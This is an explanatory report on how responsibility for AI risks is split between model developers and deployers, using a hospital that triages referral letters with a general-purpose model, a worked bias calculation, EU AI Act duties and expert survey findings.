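Guidance generally recommends a staged release, in which the developer gives access to more people only after checking what earlier users did with the model. About 62 per cent of the 76 experts thought this would reduce the risk from weapons, and 58 per cent thought it would reduce bias. The order matters because a developer cannot close a model once it has been openly released. Until then, however, outside researchers can study only what the developer lets them see. A developer could reasonably test for severe misuse before any open release and publish the weights if the tests show little danger. Such testing could be brief for a small model that sorts job applications.

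### Which duties fall to a hospital

A hospital might use a general-purpose model to sort referral letters by urgency and answer doctors' questions. The hospital is a deployer, and a mistake could harm its patients in the near term. The model's developer may be far away and have millions of other users.

| Task | What the hospital can do | What only the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find unequal errors | Compare results for its own patients | Look for causes in the training data |
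| Prevent help with weapons | Secure staff accounts | Test the model's abilities and protect its weights |
| Deal with refusals | Request an exemption and keep other references at hand | Change what the model refuses |
| Respond to an incident | Treat the patient and report what happened | Correct the model and warn other customers |

The hospital is in the best position to find unequal treatment. Suppose doctors reviewed last year's referrals and judged 1,200 of them urgent, including 200 for patients who needed an interpreter. The model had marked 150 of those 200 as urgent, and 900 of the other 1,000, so it missed 25 per cent of urgent cases among patients who needed an interpreter and 10 per cent among the rest. The developer could not have known this, because it had neither the letters nor the doctors' judgements. While the hospital looks for the cause, it can have a nurse read every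 letter that mentions an interpreter.

The hospital has no comparable way to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because it lacks the specialists and sees only the version with safeguards on. Making every hospital try would waste money. But a criminal with a stolen login might benefit from an exemption from the safeguards that the developer granted to the hospital's toxicologists, so the hospital has to control who uses those accounts.

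The law does not always divide the work this way. The EU AI Act classes systems that sort emergency patients as high-risk. If a hospital itself puts a general-purpose AI system to that use, it can take on the legal duties of a high-risk system's developer, including those on data quality and technical documentation. The company that trained the model must give documentation to organisations that build on it, but does not have to share the training data, so the hospital could be legally responsible for things it cannot inspect. Buying a finished system from a company that accepts those duties would probably be safer.

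In the Delphi survey of 24 risks reported in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts broadly agreed that primary responsibility lies with the developers of general-purpose AI and with governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable. The organisations best placed to reduce a risk therefore often have less to lose from it. Guidance does little to help buyers such as hospitals. The 13 documents in the MIT review concentrated on organisations that develop and deploy the most advanced AI systems, and the review called for more research on what purchasers, regulators and affected people can do.

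A hospital can make up for some of this by requiring the developer, in its contract, to report incidents that affect other customers and to give notice before changing the model. With a month's notice, the hospital could run the new version on last year's 1,200 urgent referrals before any patient depends on it, and check whether it misses more of them than the current version does.
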